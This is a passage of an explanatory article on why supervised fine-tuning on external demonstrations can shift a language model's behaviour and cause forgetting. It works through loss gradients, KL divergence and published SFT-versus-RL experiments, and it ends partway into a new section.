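# Why Training a Language Model to Copy External Examples Can Make It Behave Unnaturally, and When

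## What imitation fine-tuning is and what "natural" behaviour means

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which a language model learns to predict, token by token, the responses in a fixed set of examples. People write some of these examples, and other models write many of the rest. Developers use SFT to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, or to teach one model the skills of another. A common complaint is that the examples pull a model away from what it would have written itself, and that it loses some of its accuracy, earlier abilities or consistency of character as a result. Judging this complaint requires understanding what the training does and what "itself" can mean for a model.

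A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever text has followed it so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product with one factor for each token. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the field, define a language model by this product, which in full is

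$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is a response of T tokens (y_1 is the first, y_2 the second, and so on), and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the model gives the first token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.9, and the second a probability of 0.8 given the first, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Researchers call π a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, because it is a rule for choosing an action (the next token) in a given state (the text so far).

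These probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. To change this by SFT, a developer pairs the question with a demonstration, an example response such as "The capital of France is Paris." The model generates no text during this training. At each position in the demonstration, the training program computes the model's probability for the next token, then adjusts the parameters to raise that probability by an amount that depends on a loss formula.

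As Lambert points out, this is the same loss as in pretraining. The main differences are in the data and the settings. Training ignores the model's predictions of the prompt, so the model learns to answer questions rather than ask them. The learning rate, which governs step size, is also lower. For OLMo 2, an open model, it peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own training text. It samples responses to a prompt, a person, an automatic test or another model scores them, and the training program makes the better-scored ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) singles out two differences from SFT. The text comes from the model's own distribution instead of a fixed set of annotations, and RL also uses poor responses, by making them less likely. *TMS* (2026) stresses that RL's training responses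 also change as the model changes, while the target in SFT stays fixed.

### On-policy, off-policy and off-model data

Training text is on-policy when the model being trained produced it, in its current state and from the same prompt it trains on. All other text is off-policy. *On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines, 2025) compares off-policy training to watching a chess grandmaster. The moves are excellent, but the grandmaster plays them in positions a novice will rarely reach.

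Most SFT is off-policy, and Zhao and colleagues classify it that way, but the method doesn't have to be. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a version that continually draws new examples from the current model. Evidence against SFT on external text is therefore not necessarily evidence against SFT in general.

"Off-policy" also covers two situations that writers often fail to distinguish. If Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, answers an everyday chat question in its usual way and trains on that answer straight away, the answer is on-policy. If a developer adds a standing instruction to talk like a pirate, collects Qwen's answers, then removes the instruction and trains Qwen on them, the answers are off-policy. Qwen wrote them, but it would not have done so without the instruction. If Qwen instead trains on an answer from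 Llama-8B, a small model from Meta, the data is off-model, meaning off-policy text written by a different model or a person.

The pirate case is a real experiment. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that training several models on their own pirate answers did little or no damage to their abilities. The exception was IFEval, a test of following instructions exactly, which directly penalises some features of pirate talk. Training on another model's ordinary answers often considerably damaged mathematical reasoning.

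De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, chose the word "off-model" for a similar reason. They had a small Qwen model rewrite answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and then trained it on the rewrites. Most people would call such text off-policy, yet the model kept more of its accuracy on hard science questions than it did after training on GPT-4.1's own rewrites. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model did about as little harm as the small model's own, which suggests that closeness to the small model's usual output matters more than which model wrote the text.

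On-policy data also becomes off-policy as training changes the model. Thinking Machines sampled answers from Qwen3-32B, ran SFT on them and found that instruction-following declined at any practical learning rate. The company's tentative explanation is that each finite batch differs a little from the model's full distribution, so the first updates change the model slightly and the remaining samples no longer match its current distribution.

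### Natural behaviour and its measures

A model's natural behaviour on a given prompt is what the starting model would produce, meaning the model just before the fine-tuning in question. This is usually a range of possible responses with different probabilities rather than a single answer. What counts as natural depends on the starting model. A base model's natural reply to the question about France may be a question about Germany. After one round of SFT, the natural reply is "Paris", and the fine-tuned model becomes the starting model for any further fine-tuning.

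Researchers can estimate before training how foreign a set of demonstrations is to the model. They usually use perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. The two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a perplexity of about 1.2, while probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 would give about 7. If the model gave every token a probability of 1, the perplexity would be exactly 1.

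Perplexity is a fairly crude measure of how natural a text is for a model. A fluent text can have low perplexity and still reason differently from the model, so *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) proposes putting one of the model's own answers in the prompt, as a sample of its style, before scoring the candidate text. Researchers also disagree about what perplexity predicts. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) links higher perplexity in the training data to larger drops in performance on other tasks. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* reports only a weak correlation, with lists of three-digit numbers doing much less harm than chat answers despite having higher perplexity.

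Researchers use KL divergence to measure how far training has moved a model. For each possible output, they take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under one distribution to its probability under another, then average these logarithms using the first distribution's probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the starting model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5. The order matters, since the divergence is 0.37 nats with the starting model first and 0.51 with the fine-tuned model first. Shenfeld and colleagues put the starting model first and average over prompts from the new task, so they need no data from older tasks.

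To find out whether the model got worse at anything, which neither number measures, researchers rerun tests of abilities that the training was not about. A fall in these scores is called forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues used six such tests for language models, including MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Changes in style have to be checked separately. For example, Qwen models normally lay out mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, but the LessWrong post reports that this formatting disappeared after training on Llama-8B's answers.

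A large change in a model's behaviour can do little harm. A pirate accent is a conspicuous change of style, but it barely lowered the models' performance except on the instruction-following test.

### The argument in premises

The complaint has several versions, which are not all about the same problem. Wei, in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, accepts that imitation is useful for getting a model started, but argues that the model should then learn from its own attempts because its strengths differ from those of the people it would be copying. nrehiew, in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, is concerned that the dataset exists before training begins and that nothing in SFT favours a solution near the starting model over one far away. *Why do we need RLHF* connects what it calls "unnatural responses" with the difference between training, where the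 model learns from the dataset's text, and later use, where it must continue its own. A version that covers all of these has four premises.

1. The demonstrations differ from what the starting model would write. Perplexity offers a rough check for any dataset. Two kinds of difference deserve tests of their own: demonstrations that state facts the model does not know, and demonstrations that reason in another model's style.
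2. Training on the demonstrations moves the model towards them. The mathematics of the training loss determines how strong the pull is and which tokens exert most of it.
3. The movement reaches beyond the intended lesson. Studies of forgetting test this for abilities, and studies of models that change character after narrow training test it for values and unrelated behaviour.
4. The behaviour that results is worse or stranger than before. The candidates are errors that build up as the model continues its own text, invented facts, weaker reasoning, and an altered character.

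*Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence for the opening premise in mathematics. The study gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B ten attempts at each of about 48,000 problems. On the 28,752 problems the model solved at least once, the dataset's solutions had an average log-probability of −184 under the model, compared with −83 for the model's own correct solutions (closer to zero means more probable). On problems the model failed even when given the dataset's solution, those solutions averaged −296.

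These figures must be totals over whole responses, so a long solution scores badly even if its wording is familiar, and a model is bound to assign high probability to its own samples. The comparison across problems is more interesting because the demonstrations were least probable on the problems the model could not solve, where it had the most to learn. Keeping only high-probability examples may therefore discard the useful ones.

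Imitation fine-tuning moves a model towards the demonstrations almost by definition, though how far depends on the training settings. The dispute is mostly about the effects of that move. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate can substantially reduce the loss of general abilities after SFT on specialised data. If so, some of the damage that critics attribute to imitation comes from using too high a learning rate.

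### The objection from pretraining

"Unnatural" cannot simply mean "externally caused", because all of a language model's behaviour comes from outside it. Pretraining is itself imitation of external text, on a far larger scale than any fine-tuning. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is even roughly right, the "own voice" that SFT supposedly violates is a character built out of human writing, which developers then shaped, often by earlier rounds of SFT.

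Natural behaviour is not always worth keeping. Lambert prompted the base model Llama 3.1 405B with the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about gambling legislation, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. A developer who trains away this rambling wants the model's behaviour to change. Even nrehiew, who prefers on-policy methods, recommends SFT when the output format has to change drastically.

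The same goes for skills. RL can only reinforce responses that the model already produces at least sometimes, while demonstrations can introduce responses it would almost never produce on its own. After Thinking Machines fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-8B-Base on another model's reasoning for 400,000 prompts, it scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

The objection defeats the careless form of the argument but not the relative definition of natural behaviour, which makes no claim about where the behaviour came from. It also means that departing from the starting model is not harmful in itself. Critics of imitation have to point to an unrequested change or a measurable loss.

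A model's existing habits might be worth protecting whatever their origin. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* suggests that models learned through RL to reason only in their own style, so their skill may depend on that style even if parts of it first came from outside. This argument is much weaker for a base model, which has had no such RL training and has less of a working style to lose.

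## How the training loss pulls probability toward the examples

SFT moves a model towards its demonstrations by lowering a single number, the loss. For a prompt x and a demonstration y, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the whole demonstration. Since that probability is a product over tokens, the loss is a sum with one term per token:

$$L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

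A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a loss of 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. The loss reaches zero only when every demonstrated token has a probability of 1, so training keeps raising the demonstration's probability even after it has become the model's most likely response.

### The push on each token

A language model doesn't produce probabilities directly. At each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

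$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the demonstration has token y at this position, the loss there is −ln p_y, which equals −z_y plus the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. Differentiating with respect to each score gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{for the demonstrated token} \\ p_k & \text{for every other token} \end{cases}$$

Training moves the scores in the opposite direction to this gradient. It raises the demonstrated token's score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes this as training towards a "one-hot" target, which gives the demonstrated token a probability of 1 and all others 0. Each score changes in proportion to the token's target probability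 minus the model's current probability for it.

A demonstrated token gets an upward push of 0.99 if the model gives it a probability of 0.01, but only 0.10 if the model gives it a probability of 0.90. SFT therefore pushes hardest where the demonstration departs most from what the model would have written. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) points out that the downward push on an undemonstrated token is proportional to its current probability, so the most probable alternative gets the strongest push.

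The loss does not depend on how good the alternatives to the demonstrated token are. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) notes that it contains no explicit penalty for any undemonstrated token. These tokens lose probability only because all the probabilities must add up to 1. If a good alternative and a terrible one are equally likely, the loss pushes both down equally, whereas RL can penalize the terrible one specifically.

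Whether training should push hardest on unlikely tokens depends on why they are unlikely. A low probability can mean that the demonstrator made an odd choice or that the model lacks what the developer wants to teach, and the gradient is the same in both cases. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, measured the average probability that models gave to demonstrated tokens before any fine-tuning. For mathematics it was 0.81 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.76 with Llama-3.1-8B. It was about 0.50 for medical reasoning, and about 0.01 for puzzles about words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. In mathematics, ignoring demonstrated tokens with a probability below 0.2 gave better results than the ordinary loss, while on the puzzles the ordinary loss did best.

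In a long response, the loss pushes probability toward the example's tokens at hundreds or thousands of positions. *SRFT* (2025) compared the probabilities that Qwen-2.5-Math-7B gave to the tokens of the same responses before and after training. SFT substantially changed the probabilities across the whole response, while RL changed only a small subset and left those of numbers and proof statements mostly unchanged.

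### Forward and reverse KL

Over a whole dataset, the loss pulls the model towards the demonstrator's distribution, here called q. The KL divergence with the demonstrator first is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log q(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where the average runs over responses that the demonstrator writes. Training cannot change the first term, because it doesn't involve the model. The second term is the average SFT loss. Minimising the loss over enough demonstrations therefore minimises this divergence, known as the forward KL. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, derive SFT in this way from distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. SFT is the cheaper version that uses only the token the teacher happened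 to write.

The reverse KL puts the model first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\big]$$

Reverse KL averages over the model's own responses, and on-policy distillation usually minimises it. Suppose a demonstrator writes answer B half the time and answer C half the time, while a model always writes B. The reverse KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The forward KL is infinite, because the demonstrator sometimes writes an answer that the model never would. Minimising forward KL therefore pushes a model to cover everything the demonstrator does, while minimising reverse KL puts more weight on avoiding responses that the demonstrator would rarely write.

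Both divergences reach zero only when the model matches the demonstrator exactly, and Liu and colleagues note that the ideal outcome of on-policy distillation is a copy of the teacher. The order therefore matters only when the model cannot match the demonstrator fully or when training stops before it does. Reversing the order also wouldn't help with a dataset that has a single fixed answer per prompt, because if q puts all its probability on C, the reverse KL is infinite for any model that gives another answer any probability.

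### A question with four answers

Minimizing the loss can change a model more than the task requires. Suppose a question has four possible answers, each one token long. The starting model gives the correct answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.01, and the wrong answer D 0.14, so it is right 86% of the time. The dataset's only demonstration happens to be C.

Training to the limit gives C a probability of 1. The divergence of the new model from the starting model is

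$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{start}) = 1 \times \ln\frac{1}{0.01} = 4.61 \text{ nats}$$

Another way to make the model always correct is to remove D and multiply the probabilities of the other three answers by 1/0.86, which raises them to about 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The divergence from the starting model is then −ln 0.86 = 0.15 nats. Of the distributions that are always correct, this one is closest to the starting model. The solution that SFT approaches is about thirty times as far away and no more accurate. RL that scores answers only as right or wrong gives C no advantage over A, and *RL's Razor* argues that RL tends to find nearby solutions.

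The new model has to come first in these calculations. If the starting model came first, both divergences would be infinite, because the starting model sometimes answers D and the new models never do.

The choice of demonstration makes a large difference. If the dataset had contained A, full training would have ended at −ln 0.60 = 0.51 nats.

How the probabilities change during training matters, as well as their final values. The table below shows the effect of applying the gradient directly to the four scores, with a step size of 1 and C as the demonstration.

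| Step | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (correct, demonstrated) | D (wrong) | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The model's accuracy falls before it rises, even though the demonstration is correct. Training pushes A down the most because A is the most likely answer. C is still too rare to take up all the probability that A loses, so some of it goes to D. By the fourth step, the model is slightly more accurate than at the start, at a distance of 1.9 nats. A real model computes its scores from parameters shared across all prompts, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't predict any particular training run.

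### One reference among many good wordings

Ordinary prose and reasoning are full of choices like the one between A, B and C. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the example of a solution in which "determine" can replace "calculate" and the final answer stays correct. If the demonstration has "calculate" and the model prefers "determine", the loss penalizes that preference the same way it would penalize an arithmetic mistake. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the loss raises the likelihood of the responses in the data without accounting for other plausible ones.

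Variety in the dataset reduces this problem. If demonstrators write "calculate" in 60% of similar passages and "determine" in 40%, a model that learns the general pattern will minimise its loss by giving the two words about those probabilities. If the model memorises which word belongs to which prompt, it will give the other word little probability. Memorisation is more likely when the dataset is small and the model makes many passes through it. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) partly attributes the narrower output of fine-tuned models to this kind of overfitting on small, curated datasets.

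*TMS* (Trajectory-Mixed Supervision) proposes a training method based on two faults it identifies in SFT. The first comes from keeping the reference answers fixed. When the model comes to favour a different correct response, the reference becomes improbable, and the resulting large corrections may damage unrelated abilities. The second is that the model settles on one way of solving a problem when many would work.

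To support the first claim, the study trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and recorded the loss on the training solutions and on held-out solutions of the same kind. It also tracked ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test not used in training.

| Training step | MATH accuracy | Training loss | ARC-Challenge accuracy | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.1% | 1.85 | 66.9% | 1.88 |
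| 500 | 52.5% | 0.85 | 59.1% | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 56.5% | 0.42 | 52.3% | 0.44 |
| 2,000 | 61.2% | 0.15 | 49.5% | 0.67 |
| 5,000 | 62.4% | 0.04 | 45.2% | 0.98 |

The training loss falls throughout, while the held-out loss rises after step 1,000. If the losses are averages per token, as their size suggests, the typical probability of a held-out token rose from 0.15 to 0.64 and then dropped to 0.38. Accuracy on MATH kept improving during that drop, so the model was finding more correct answers while assigning lower probability to the way the reference solutions reached them.

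The figures fit the paper's explanation of forgetting less well. The ARC-Challenge score fell 14.6 points before the held-out loss began to rise and 7.1 points afterwards, so most of the damage came while the model was still getting better at predicting unseen solutions. There is also little sign late in training of the large corrections that the explanation relies on. The push on a demonstrated token, 1 − p, never exceeds its loss, −ln p, so the average push on the training solutions was at most 0.04 by the end. The held-out solutions exert no push because the model doesn't train on them. If large corrections did the damage, they did it early, when the demonstrations were least familiar to the model.

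The run may also have been unusually harsh. Its learning rate was apparently 1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the peak that OLMo 2 used for SFT. The paper reports two passes through the data in batches of 256, which would take about 60 steps on MATH's 7,500 training problems, so a run of 5,000 steps must have used other settings or repeated the data many more times.

For the second fault, *TMS* drew many answers to each MATH problem and measured their entropy, which is higher when the final answers are more varied. SFT lowered the entropy from 2.45 to 0.85. RL lowered it only to 1.35, with about the same accuracy on a single attempt (63.5%, against 62.4% after SFT). Some of this narrowing is welcome, since a model that knows the answer should keep giving it. SFT also did not reduce the range of problems the model could solve. The share it solved at least once in 100 attempts rose from 62% to 66%, though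 RL raised that share further, to 73.9%.

### Disruption, readaptation and overfitting

The temporary fall in accuracy in the four-answer example can also occur in real training. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, first dropped, then rose above its starting level, and finally fell back slightly.

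The paper, which introduces a training method called CHORD, explains the curve in three phases. First, the demonstrations disrupt the model's established way of answering before it has learned a new one. The model then readapts and begins to reason like the expert. Finally, with further training on a limited set of solutions, it overfits and its responses become less varied.

Other tests in the paper measured the disruption and the recovery. After one epoch (one pass through 5,000 demonstrations), accuracy fell from 43.8% to 42.5% on AMC, a school mathematics competition, and from 11.7% to 8.5% on the harder AIME'24. The best SFT checkpoint reached 55.9% and 15.8%. Both changes were larger when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned to call software tools from 500 of DeepSeek-R1's examples. Its score fell from 46.2% to 34.0% after one epoch, and the best checkpoint scored 69.8%.

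These results have two caveats. The mathematics model's scores on two other tests, AIME'25 and the broad exam MMLU-Pro, rose slightly after the single epoch. Zhang and colleagues also tried several learning rates and training lengths and chose the best checkpoints by their test scores, which makes the recovery look better than it was.

The response lengths suggest that the model picked up the expert's habit of reasoning at length before it could use that reasoning to finish a problem. The original model used an average of 659 tokens on a mathematics problem, while the expert demonstrations averaged 6,132. After one epoch, the model averaged 9,966 tokens, far more than the expert. The average fell to 8,442 at the best checkpoint.

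Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found a similar dip and recovery in base models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 correct mathematical solutions by Qwen3-32B. After one epoch its mathematics had improved, but it followed instructions less well than before. After eight epochs it had passed its starting level in several areas that the training data did not cover:

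- From 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.
- From 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.
- From 64.2% to 68.9% on the instruction-following test IFEval.

Responses were longest when performance was weakest. Early checkpoints often wandered repeatedly down unproductive paths, and later ones reached better answers in less text.

The study also casts doubt on the idea that training inevitably ends in overfitting. Doubling the training to 16 epochs left most scores stable or better as long as the learning rate gradually decreased. Scores fell broadly only when Ren and colleagues trained for 16 epochs at double the learning rate and never lowered it. For the same number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave a higher score on AIME'24 (61.7%) than one pass over 20,000 examples (48.0%).

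Recovery depended on the quality of the data. After the same training schedule on NuminaMath, a set of lower-quality solutions, the model's programming score was 20.4%, well below where it started. Testing a model only once could therefore make imitation look very harmful or very effective, depending on the dataset and when the test was run.

### Distance, harm and early stopping

The gradient explains why SFT can move a model a long way, but a large move isn't necessarily harmful. In the four-answer example, the model that always answers C is never wrong, and if C is the only answer in the format a developer needs, learning to give it every time requires a move of 4.61 nats. In the keyboard-character puzzles, demonstrated tokens start with an average probability of about 0.01, so a model can hardly learn anything without moving far.

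*TMS* proves a limit on how much damage a given distance can do. If a task scores each response between 0 and 1, the change in the expected score satisfies

$$|\text{change in score}| \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{start})}$$

for a single prompt. At 0.15 nats the limit is 0.55, while removing D actually changed the chance of a correct answer by 0.14. Beyond half a nat the limit exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. A small divergence thus guarantees that performance has not changed much, but a large one is compatible with great harm, great improvement or no change at all. The guarantee also covers only the prompts on which someone measures the divergence. A model can barely move on its training questions and still move a long way on others, because all of them share the same parameters.

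Training also seldom reaches the end point. The learning rate scales every update, so a small learning rate can teach the model most of the new skill while changing it much less. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) compared two SFT runs that taught Qwen2.5-7B to use tools. The run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier performance on other tests. Both runs copied external demonstrations with the same loss, so the form of the loss cannot explain the difference.

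Stopping after fewer steps is a less dependable safeguard. Joshi and colleagues found that severe forgetting, where it occurred, began early in training, and they conclude that fewer epochs would not have prevented it. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the model was still in the dip after a single epoch, and a smaller learning rate further weakened its gains outside mathematics. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar split in the wider literature. Several studies find that reasoning SFT needs many epochs to work well on its own, while others find that early checkpoints make better starting points for later RL.

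A developer cannot tell from the training loss whether a run has caused catastrophic forgetting. Joshi and colleagues tracked the loss and the distance the parameters had moved, and neither noticeably distinguished the runs that caused it from those that did not.

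## Distance from the starting model and the loss of other abilities

Two research groups have argued that SFT makes models forget because its training text comes from outside the model, and that RL largely avoids this because the model trains on its own responses. A third group argued in November 2026 that much of the reported forgetting came from badly chosen training settings. If the third group is right, developers can lower the learning rate instead of changing their data or training method, which they would need to do if external text were the cause.

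### KL on the new task as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For SFT, they took mathematical solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and chemistry answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and kept only those with the right final answer. For RL, they used the same prompts with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward depended only on correctness, and the loss included no penalty for distance from the starting model. They also taught a robot-control model to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

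Every choice of settings trades learning against forgetting differently, so the group trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs that each method achieved. RL improved the new task while scores on older tests stayed almost level. SFT also improved the new task but lowered those scores, most severely in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp fall. Repeating the chemistry experiment with SFT on 7B and 14B models gave the same trade-off.

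They then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned one, with the starting model first, measured on prompts from the new task. Language-model runs take too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so they tested this on a small image classifier. The network first learned to name items of clothing and to label handwritten digits as odd or even, using 500 images for each task. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers for a picture of a 4. Next, they fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

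One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 and 4 for even digits and 1 and 5 for odd ones. When the group plotted forgetting against KL, the runs from both datasets and from RL fell along a single curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Reverse KL accounted for 93%, and the size of the change in the network's weights for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, the same kind of curve accounted for 71%.

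*GFT* (2026) reports the same ordering of methods in mathematical training. SFT moved the model furthest from its base and caused the largest drop in performance on older sets of arithmetic word problems, while GRPO moved it little and caused little loss.

### Changing the labels and keeping the loss

Distance and forgetting could be correlated only because SFT causes both. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues kept SFT and changed only the labels. For each image, they took the starting network's probabilities, removed the digits of the wrong parity and rescaled the rest, the same operation that removed the wrong answer D in the earlier four-answer example. Of all distributions that are always correct, the result is the closest to the starting network's. They drew training labels, called oracle labels, from this distribution. With these labels, SFT forgot less than RL did.

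Networks that are all perfectly accurate on parity can lie at different distances from the starting network, measured by KL divergence with the new network first. If the starting network spreads its probability evenly over the five digits of the right parity, as its first training encouraged it to, a network that answers 0 for every even digit is ln 5 = 1.61 nats away. One that splits its answers evenly between 0 and 4 is ln 2.5 = 0.92 nats away, and one that learns the oracle labels is at distance zero.

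These SFT runs used the same loss and trained on fixed labels without negative examples. Changing only the labels took SFT from worse than RL to better, so the forgetting must come from the target distribution rather than the algorithm. The target distribution is the particular set of correct answers that the labels lead the network towards. The group also fine-tuned a network by SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network. The fine-tuned network matched the RL-trained one on both tasks, so external data did no extra harm when it led to a solution near the starting model.

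RL differs from SFT both in the source of its text and in its use of wrong answers. To test which difference mattered, the group compared GRPO and SFT with two other methods on the chemistry task. One sampled answers from the current model and trained only on the correct ones, which amounts to SFT on constantly refreshed data, and it behaved like GRPO. The other trained on both right and wrong answers from an external source, and it behaved like SFT. Learning from wrong answers therefore did not explain why RL better preserved the model's other abilities.

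Training a model on its own samples may keep it close to the starting model because of how filtering changes the distribution of answers. If a model writes many answers and a filter discards the wrong ones, the rest follow the model's own distribution, rescaled over the correct answers. This is the always-correct distribution nearest to the model's own, and each update moves the model towards it. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the process ends at the closest correct policy the model can represent, though they note that neural networks do not generally meet those conditions.

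Nobody can build oracle labels this way for a language model, because that would mean listing every correct response to a prompt. The experiment that isolates the target distribution therefore uses a network with ten possible outputs. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion for language models. It ties forgetting to how well the training text fits the situations the model itself gets into, rather than to the likelihood loss alone.

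### Old and fresh data from the same model

If external authorship causes the loss of other abilities, a model should keep them when it trains on its own answers. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models were trained on instruction following, MMLU exam questions and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. One version of SFT used correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, and another used correct answers the model itself had written before training began. The paper compared SFT with GRPO.

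The table gives the results for the two larger models, in percentage points. "Lost" is the average drop on the tests the model was not trained for, so a negative number means an improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT on 70B answers: gained | Lost | GRPO: gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
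| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Training on the model's own initial answers did not reliably help. When Llama-3.2-1B learned instruction following, its scores on other tests fell 6.9 points after training on its own answers and 26.2 points after training on the 70B model's. On MMLU, the drop was larger with its own answers, at 34.6 points, than with the 70B model's, at 28.9.

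Refreshing the data worked much better. Chen and colleagues had two Qwen models write new answers at the start of each epoch and trained them on the correct ones. The models did at least as well on the new task as with SFT on the 70B answers, with little or no forgetting. SFT on text saved from an RL run also caused only slightly more forgetting than RL itself. These results support Thinking Machines' suspicion that a model's own samples go out of date as training changes it.

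The researchers also tested GRPO's penalty on distance from the starting model and its comparison of answers within a group. Removing the penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following. Models trained on Countdown with REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm that lacks the comparison, learned much less (7.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B) than those trained with GRPO but forgot no more.

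### A simulation with one peak and two

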